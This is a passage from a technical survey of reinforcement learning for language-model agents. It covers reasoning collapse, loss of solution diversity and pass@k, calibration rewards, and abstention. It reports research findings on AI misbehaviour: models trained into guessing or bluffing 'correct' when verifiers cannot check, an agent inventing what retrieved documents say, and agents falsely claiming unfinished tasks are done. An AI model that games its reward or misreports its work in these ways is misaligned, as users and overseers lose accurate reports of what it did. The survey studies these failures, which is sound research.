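Shorter reasoning may simply be more efficient. In the earlier RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning in Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Models trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the original puzzles, compared with 21.5% for models trained to reason. On puzzles with a new vocabulary, they solved 26.2%, compared with 18.8%. Reasoning evidently did not help much on these puzzles, so the models lost little by writing less of it.

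In Bandit, reasoning shrank from 66 tokens to 18, but it still helped. Models trained to reason chose correctly every time between two professions they had not seen in training, compared with 81% for models trained without reasoning. When the researchers reversed the usual link between professions and payoffs, reasoning stayed longer, at 31 tokens. This suggests that training shortened reasoning less where the task required more thought, which would be efficient.

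Some reasoning became worse. Wang and colleagues also found attempts in which the model described a situation that did not exist and still earned a high reward. Counting tokens can't distinguish such an attempt from one with sound reasoning.

### Reasoning detached from the evidence

A search agent's reasoning can also follow the required format while ignoring its own plan or the documents it retrieves. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to divide a question into smaller ones before searching. For each smaller question, the agent had to reason about what it needed, search, and summarize what it found. Most of the reward came from the final answer, but an agent whose answer was entirely wrong could still earn a little for correct formatting and for reasoning that shared words with the plan.

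The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B learned the format but wrote generic reasoning that did not address the questions in its plan. Its entropy was about 0.06 at the start and stayed there. Qian and colleagues call this prior collapse because they think instruction tuning had narrowed the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The base version started with an entropy of about 0.5. It learned to summarize its search results and then to plan successfully.

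In an example from the instruction-tuned model, the agent had to name the singer of a country song. It ran the same search twice and claimed that the retrieved documents named Guy Sebastian, although none of them mentioned him. The correct answer was Chris Young. The agent wrote only the plan and the summaries and left out its reasoning before both searches, so the example is not a clean case of generic reasoning.

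Unlike template collapse, prior collapse has low entropy and is suspected to begin before reinforcement learning. The researchers did not measure mutual information, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the account in *RAGEN-2*. To remedy prior collapse, they trained the model before reinforcement learning on 4,500 successful examples from a small model that had already learned to plan. Entropy then started between 0.12 and 0.28 in all eight models they checked. On questions that required several facts, the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model gave exactly correct answers 36.9% of the time, compared with 32.2% for an earlier method without planning.

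Another experiment by Qian and colleagues shows how reasoning can depend on the prompt and still be useless. Normally, the agent got full credit for matching its plan once the word overlap passed a low threshold. When they removed the threshold and rewarded the amount of overlap directly, the agent began copying its plan word for word into its reasoning. Training collapsed around step 90, and the score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The copied text would probably have scored high on the mutual-information gauge, because each plan was specific to its question.

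## Does training narrow what an agent can do?

Training can raise an agent's average success while reducing the range of problems it solves or the number of ways it solves each one. Researchers call the loss of distinct solutions diversity collapse. This loss matters when a developer samples many attempts and keeps one that passes, or when an agent's usual approach fails and it needs another.

### Counting attempts

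The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers average this over a set of problems. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems with probability 0.2. The trained model solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

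| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 16 | 97% | 60% |

The trained model is much better for someone who takes the first answer and much worse for someone who can check sixteen.

In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate how many groups of k attempts would contain at least one:

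$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 79%. To measure reliability, researchers use pass^k instead of pass@k. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### The dispute of 2025

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given many attempts (large k). Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find but does not extend what it can solve, an effect that became known as sharpening.

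Other work that year supported them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that when a problem has several correct solutions, RLVR tends to reinforce the one the model was already most likely to produce. If the model is unlikely to produce any of them, RLVR can instead reinforce a confident wrong answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviewed the sceptics' evidence and largely agreed with them, but attributed some reported failures to token limits and unsolvable test items.

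There were two main replies. *ProRL* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning if it runs long enough. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k gives credit for correct guesses. A model that guesses correctly one time in 50 has a pass@256 of over 99%, even if it never works the problem out. They therefore scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

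### Training on problems already solved

By mid-2026 researchers were asking why pass@k falls at large k, and whether the fall hides real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight attempts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, the model's average pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

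Researchers call it overtraining when updates continue on a problem whose pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, is already close to 1. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at a rate of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is close to zero for large $k$ unless $p$ is tiny. For example, if one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimate of $p$ is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most.

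However, one success in eight attempts is weak evidence of a problem's true success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty by assuming that all success rates are equally likely before any attempts are made. With this assumption, the expected gain for a problem with no successes is still about 33 times that for a problem with one.

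To test the idea, they trained models only on problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes lowered it. Because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails, they gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training made the model's wrong answers less probable.

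Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in ordinary training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the average pass@256 fell. This weakens the inference that a lower pass@256 means the model learned nothing new. It doesn't prove that the newly solved problems were beyond the base model, because a model that solves a problem on 0.4% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 36% of the time.

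Their remedy weights each problem by its expected gain and skips those with almost none. It also reduces the weight of positive rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of skipping. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. With the remedy, pass@1 was 75.6% and pass@256 was 96.6%. With another method that emphasizes negative rewards, stopping training after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on one benchmark from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

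Some of the gain in pass@1 also comes from how the model presents its answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in a response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark.

### How a correct solution loses probability

If training raises the success rate on a problem, pass@k on that problem rises too, however similar the solutions become. A fall in overall pass@k must therefore come from other problems. Overtraining on one problem can explain the fall only indirectly, by changing weights that the model also uses for the others.

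Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, propose an account of how this happens. They call sharpening moderate if every correct approach to a problem becomes more probable or at least keeps its probability, and excessive if any correct approach becomes less probable. They prove that with unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the ideal update is always moderate. With a group of $G$ attempts, the update instead moves the model toward

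$$\hat{\pi}(o_i) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of attempts that used approach $o_i$, $A_i$ is their advantage, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An approach that nobody sampled has $N_i = 0$, so its new probability is its old one divided by $Z'$.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a group of eight happens to miss a rare but correct approach:

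| Approach | Probability before | Attempts | Probability the update aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 60% | 6 | 76% |
| Rare and correct | 10% | 0 | 8% |
| Wrong | 30% | 2 | 16% |

The chance of a correct answer rises from 70% to 84%, but the rare approach loses a fifth of its probability even though it never fails. In 43% of cases, a group of eight attempts will not include it. *F-GRPO* (2026) also links the loss of rare solutions to small groups.

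Losing the rare approach does no harm on this problem, but that approach may be the only one that works on a related problem, and the shared weights make it less likely there too. Fan and colleagues show this in a toy classifier whose inputs are four numbers. They trained it on inputs representing Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as labels. It always collapsed onto one label, which depended on chance early in training, and larger groups only delayed the collapse. Its accuracy also fell on Siamese cats, which it never trained on, and fell faster when the Siamese inputs were more similar to the Persian ones.

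The toy example shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't measure how much the mechanism matters in a language model. Fan and colleagues trained language models with a correction that gives more weight to successes on hard problems. With the correction, a 14-billion-parameter model reached an average pass@8 of 78.8%, compared with 76.4% under GRPO. They don't report the base model's score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the correction keeps pass@k from falling below the base model's.

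*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found the damage on prompts that the base model solves only through repeated sampling, as this account predicts. The pattern held across three random seeds.

### Lost skills and unused ones

If a model no longer produces a solution, it may have lost the skill or just stopped trying that approach. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using the number puzzle Countdown. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure coverage, the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model during PPO training.

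| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Whether training narrowed this model depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Coverage fell by two thirds after step 50 but ended slightly above the untrained model's, so comparing only the untrained and final models would have hidden the loss. Much of the early rise in coverage may reflect better formatting, because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in the required format.

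Zhou and Li then started the model's solution with a valid first number and operator, such as "4 ×", and let the model continue. At step 275, the model completed a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time when they supplied it and 1.8% of the time when they didn't. At step 50, supplying the opening had led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time. Training had made the model less likely to start these solutions, even though it had become better at finishing them.

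They found 28 kinds of opening that the model used at step 50 but not once in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings, the model reached a valid solution 52.9% of the time at step 275, compared with 47.5% at step 50. The model could still use these openings, but Countdown is a favourable case because only six to ten tokens remain after the opening, and longer problems leave more room for error. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that a trained model no longer used, it solved the problem in 85.0% of attempts at grade-school problems and 71.3% on the harder MATH500 set.

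A model can still lose an unused skill in practice. At step 275, the model could not solve 33 problems it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 ordinary attempts at each. Asking for a different method raised coverage only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Mixing some of the later layers' weights with those from step 50 raised it to 15.2%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Other evidence also suggests that training changes a few decisions rather than the whole solution. Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that trained and base models behave almost identically at most tokens. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's text recovered the gain from training, and inserting a few of the base model's choices into the trained model's text removed it.

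Pass@k can miss a narrowing in how a model solves problems. In tests by Zhou and Li on six sets of mathematics problems, RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% and left its pass@64 at about 76%, but the share of its attempts with a distinct sequence of calculations fell from 78% to 44%. On one problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backward from the final number in ten of its 59 correct answers. The trained model still solved the problem, but it didn't work backward in any of its 64 answers.

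### Does falling entropy set a ceiling?

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed that a model pays for better performance with policy entropy. They fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and score $R$ with the formula

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from training runs. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the formula predicts a maximum score of $b-a$. If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0.8, the predicted score would be 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5, and 60% at zero. A model whose entropy ran out early would then have little room to improve.

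A fitted curve does not show that falling entropy causes the gains, or that the same constants would apply if a developer kept entropy high. Fan and colleagues object that most work on entropy treats it as a resource to conserve, without explaining whether it must collapse for the model to improve or collapses because of the algorithm.

Zhou and Li give an example that favours the second view. The OLMo-3 7B model went through supervised training, then preference training, then RLVR. From the first stage to the last, its pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%. The entropy of its first calculation fell only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.14. This shows that a model can become much more accurate without settling on one way to begin, though it doesn't directly test the formula, which concerns entropy over all tokens.

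Average entropy is also a poor measure of lost solutions. If training changes only a few decisive tokens, as Qwen Pilot reports, the average may barely move when a solution disappears. Entropy is also a poor guide to useful variety in template collapse and in *ECHO*, where the fall in entropy was healthy.

### What happens with agents

Researchers have published few results of this kind for agents, and those few differ from the results for mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction. The limit on rounds matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra rounds. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

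Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the same 200 search questions, one with GRPO and the other by imitating expert trajectories. The first three rows of the table show how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing one search after another | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
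| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Distinct search sequences per question of the first kind | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

On the questions that needed one search after another, the GRPO agent scored slightly lower than the untrained model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at about four attempts and stayed ahead, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The agent's searches had not become less varied.

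Zhai and colleagues offer only slight evidence for their conclusion that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. Five questions were solvable only after GRPO and one only before it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the two models were equally good. Their definition of expansion also requires a problem that the base model can't solve in any number of attempts, which 64 attempts can't establish. Their own analysis suggests that training shifted probability among strategies the model already had. There is stronger evidence that the GRPO agent could solve more questions than the supervised agent, because nine were solvable only by the GRPO agent and one only by the supervised agent.

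Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar advantage at larger k in four other environments, but only when the agent had enough turns. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the normal turn limit and with the full limit. The last column is for a version of GRPO that varied the turn limit during training.

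| Task | Turn limit | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Quarter | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| Frozen Lake | Full | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Writing code | Quarter | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Writing code | Full | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Calling tools | Quarter | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Calling tools | Full | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Database queries | Quarter | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% |
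| Database queries | Full | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

GRPO helped on every task under the full limit, but when the limit was cut to a quarter, the trained agent did worse than the untrained one on every task. Zhu and colleagues checked that the tasks were still possible under the shorter limit.

They traced the pattern to recovery from mistakes. They put a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in the same situations before and after training and compared its next actions. The trained version's action was better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the Frozen Lake situations. After an inserted error, it was better in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. Training had made the agent better at repairing errors but not at choosing individual steps, which is a problem if an action can't be undone. In the coding task, overall reward rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of a step fell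 by 0.097.

This may also explain why agents gain at large k when mathematics models often don't. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as much probability as its own. But a long task needs many suitable actions in a row, and if each of fifty actions has a probability of 0.9, all fifty occur only 0.5% of the time. Small changes at each step can make such a sequence much more likely, so that after training it appears within a realistic number of attempts.

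The April 2026 survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* still described the base model's limits as "largely unbreached". The newer results show that this claim is too broad for agents at any practical number of attempts, though those results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Transfer and forgetting

An agent may do well only in the environment and harness that it trained in. Controlled evidence is also thin, and most of it comes from changing one feature at a time. Zhu and colleagues' agents lost their advantage when only the turn limit changed, and varying the limit in training largely fixed this. In Hao and colleagues' tool-use experiments, the model that had learned from supervised training alone failed when only the call format changed. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, training on search did not change how many mathematics problems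 the model solved, since the trained and untrained models each solved three that the other missed.

None of these experiments trains an agent in one complete harness and tests it on the same tasks in another, so a gain on a benchmark could partly reflect familiarity with the harness.

Forgetting has had more attention. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an argument by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training because it keeps the model closer to the base model in KL divergence. They reason that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, while supervised training can pull the model toward text it would rarely write. Zhai and colleagues' results on search tasks fit this argument. On questions that needed one search after another, the supervised model failed seven that the untrained model could solve and solved three that it couldn't,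 while the GRPO model lost one and gained five. On mathematics, however, the supervised model did best.

Reinforcement learning does not prevent forgetting. The smaller *Arctic-SWE* agent, for example, got worse at its retired tasks. A small average KL divergence does not rule out forgetting either, because a few changed tokens can determine which solution the model attempts.

The effect of supervised training also depends on the training examples. Zhou and Li trained a Countdown model on several listed solutions to each problem. It covered 70.9% of the valid solutions with a pass@1 of 33.3%, while the late GRPO model covered 26.8% with a pass@1 of 42.9%. Increasing the number of examples per problem from one to eight raised coverage from 47.1% to 76.6%. The comparison favors the supervised model because it was shown solutions that GRPO would have had to discover. Zhai and colleagues' supervised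 agent, which lost most of its variety, learned from a narrow set of expert searches.

### When narrowing does harm

A model that always solves the cookie problem with algebra has lost nothing its user needs. Such narrowing is useful specialization if the agent drops slow or unreliable methods and still succeeds when conditions change. It is harmful if the agent can no longer solve tasks that an earlier version could.

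Average scores can't distinguish specialization from harm, because new successes can hide losses. A better test compares the earlier and later versions of the agent task by task, on tasks outside the training set, with the same number of attempts and turns. It then blocks the method the later version uses most. Suppose a coding agent used to find bugs either by running the tests or by reading the code, and after training it always runs the tests. If the test runner is unavailable and the agent reads the code and fixes as many bugs as before, it has specialized. If it keeps trying to run the tests and fails on bugs that the earlier version fixed, training has done harm.

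The developer could then supply the first step of the abandoned method, as Zhou and Li did, to see whether the agent can still finish it. If it can, the skill remains, and the developer needs to make the agent choose the method more often. If it can't but the earlier version could, the agent has to learn the skill again.

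## Does rewarding correct answers teach agents to bluff?

Most verifiers reward correct answers and give every other response the same score. A model that says "I don't know" therefore earns no more than one that invents an answer, so training encourages guessing. An agent can also claim to have finished a task when it hasn't.

Researchers measure calibration, abstention and false claims of success separately, and one can change without the others changing. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Abstention means declining to answer. An agent makes a false claim of success when it reports that it finished a task but the state of the environment shows that it didn't. For example, a coding agent that states 30% confidence in every patch and is correct about 30% of the time is well calibrated, even though it never abstains.

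### The incentive to guess

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, then a guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ on average. Guessing therefore earns a higher average reward than admitting ignorance for any $q$ above 0, however small.

Suppose that two of eight attempts at a question are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". Under GRPO, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The six attempts that gave an answer have an average advantage of +0.19, so the update makes answering more likely and abstaining less likely.

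A penalty $c$ for wrong answers changes the incentive. Answering now earns $q - c(1-q)$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the threshold is 50%. A model that is 60% likely to be right gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 40% likely to be right loses 0.2. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%.

### Lost refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, without a penalty for wrong answers. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Training lowered the refusal rate of all four. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one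 set before training and 8% afterwards.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those problems only. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

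The model trained this way also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may have refused most factual questions, answerable or not.

Recognizing that a question has no answer is different from admitting that one can't answer it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates the two by using a second model to sort responses into answers, claims that the question is unanswerable, and other abstentions. The paper measures stated confidence with a separate prompt.

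### Penalties for wrong answers

*Honesty Is a Race* tested the penalty on grade-school problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that rate, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward if the penalty is $0.701/0.299$, about 2.34.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Problems declined after 100 steps |
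|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems rose above 75% within 40 steps. With the highest penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although answering those would probably have earned more reward. Training mostly changed how willing the model was to answer at all. It did little to teach the model which problems to decline, though with the penalty of 2.93 the model declined 11% of the harder problems and 1% of the rest.

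*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) points out that standard GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose six attempts in a group are wrong and two say "I don't know". Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. The size matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare in training.

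This explains why an earlier attempt to train a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt failed. Developers wanted users to be able to ask for answers only when the model was, say, 90% sure, but the model behaved much the same whatever the target. He et al. dropped the division by the standard deviation. A target of 90% also needs a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, which can destabilize training. They therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. Scaling every reward by the same factor leaves the confidence threshold unchanged.

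A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics and factual questions and tested on eight benchmarks. When the target accuracy for answered questions rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% on average. Its average accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target. By a rough calculation from these averages, wrong answers fell from 26% to 10% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 55% to 41%.

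### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach has the model state its confidence and rewards it for being accurate about it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If the model gives an answer with confidence $q$, its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

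$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model's average reward for an answer is highest when its stated confidence equals $p$, the answer's probability of being correct, so exaggerating lowers the reward. With a 40% chance of being right, the model earns 0.16 on average if its stated confidence is 40% and −0.20 if it is 100%. The highest average reward it can earn rises with $p$, so it still does best by giving its most probable answer.

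Not every scoring rule has this second property. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a model can earn more by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5$ on average, about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and removed some passages to create uncertainty. They report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence.

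| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence that ordinary RLVR damages calibration is weaker. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, and on HotpotQA RLVR lowered the calibration error because accuracy rose. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error grew by 0.06. In both cases the RLVR model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1, which suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% for every answer.

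RLCR also has drawbacks. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, which raised the average HotpotQA response from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09. On mathematics, RLCR only matched the calibration error of the separate classifier, which was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A version that began with some supervised training had the best calibration on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under RLVR. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR models remained overconfident and could assign high confidence to contradictory answers.

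RLCR doesn't teach abstention either. The best average reward, $p^2$, is never negative, so the reward always encourages an answer. Someone else must decide what level of confidence is too low to act on.

Later methods consider confidence at different stages of an attempt. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as in the final answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an attempt at a question will succeed from confidence in a particular answer. If two of eight attempts succeed, the model should be 25% confident before it starts, but after an attempt its confidence should depend on the answer it found. A coding agent could use its initial confidence to decide whether to take on a task, and its confidence after the attempt to decide whether to submit the patch.

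### Claims that the verifier can't check

All these rewards need a verifier that recognizes wrong answers. The main experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* use a task where the verifier can't always do this. The model must label a Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the function fails, which the verifier can test. But passing tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the reward is $b$ for every answer of "correct", true or not, and $r$ for a working counterexample.

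On a buggy function, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, trying to find one earns $pr$ on average. The basic prediction is that honesty survives if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models had a success rate of 0.735 before training, and a bluff earned 0.3. A working counterexample therefore had to earn more than 0.41 (0.3 / 0.735) for an attempt to earn more than a bluff on average.

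The researchers tested the prediction on two code models with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters. They had tests that could expose the buggy functions, but left those tests out of the reward for "correct" to imitate bugs that tests miss. The table shows the share of buggy functions each model called buggy at the end of training, and the share of correct functions it called correct.

| $pr/b$ | Qwen coder: buggy | Qwen coder: correct | Phi-3.5: buggy | Phi-3.5: correct |
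|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At values below 1, both models learned to call every function correct. At 1.25 the reward favours honesty, but the models first stopped reporting bugs almost entirely and were still recovering when training ended. Stopping the Qwen run at step 40 would have produced a model that called no function buggy.

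The early fall comes from the functions that really are correct. Training properly makes "correct" more likely on those, but the shared weights also make it more likely on buggy ones. A more exact condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate, weighted toward functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct functions. As the model settles on those, $\kappa$ shrinks. When the researchers trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on buggy functions alone, the early fall disappeared, although the model soon called every correct function buggy.

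The same spillover sets an upper limit on the reward for finding bugs. The researchers calculated that above a ratio of about 2.2, training would push the models to report bugs that don't exist. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

Below 1, bluffing earns more reward at first, so the model attempts honest answers less often. The attempts it still makes teach it to succeed more often, and honesty can recover if the success rate rises far enough before the attempts disappear.

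The researchers tested this on logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Again, the reward did not check claims that the conclusion follows. In four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts on puzzles where the conclusion doesn't follow dropped, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so improving earned nothing extra. In those runs, the share of honest verdicts ended at 1% or less. This is good evidence that improvement under the verifier caused the recovery.

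The researchers also predicted in advance that, on harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, each run with a working verifier would have a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three runs recovered fully, though they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with almost zero under the lottery.

Across seven combinations of model and task, including the grade-school problems, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20% or less. The basic prediction was less reliable below 1, where some runs also avoided collapse. The evidence for code is limited to one run at each ratio, with no clear outcome between 0.95 and 2. All the tasks ask for a single answer, so the results may not carry over to long agent trajectories. The experiments also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can move the threshold.

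The researchers call the collapse bluffing because the models kept information that their answers no longer reflected. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the logic-puzzle model's internal activations. After honesty collapsed, the classifier's scores still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although most puzzles now fell on the "follows" side of its original cutoff. The models could apparently still tell the cases apart, but this doesn't show that they intended to deceive anyone.

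The race also suggests fixing the problem by rewarding honest answers generously until the model gets better at them, then cutting the reward. On the harder puzzles, three runs trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for the earlier runs at the same ratio.

### When agents report unfinished work as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied what agents report after they fail. A failed attempt counts as a false success if the agent says it completed the task, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. It counts as an honest failure if the agent admits that it couldn't finish.

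The first three rows of the table come from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, with agents built on eight families of recent models. The last row comes from AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in personal apps and record whether they succeeded.

| Setting | Failed attempts | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
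| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
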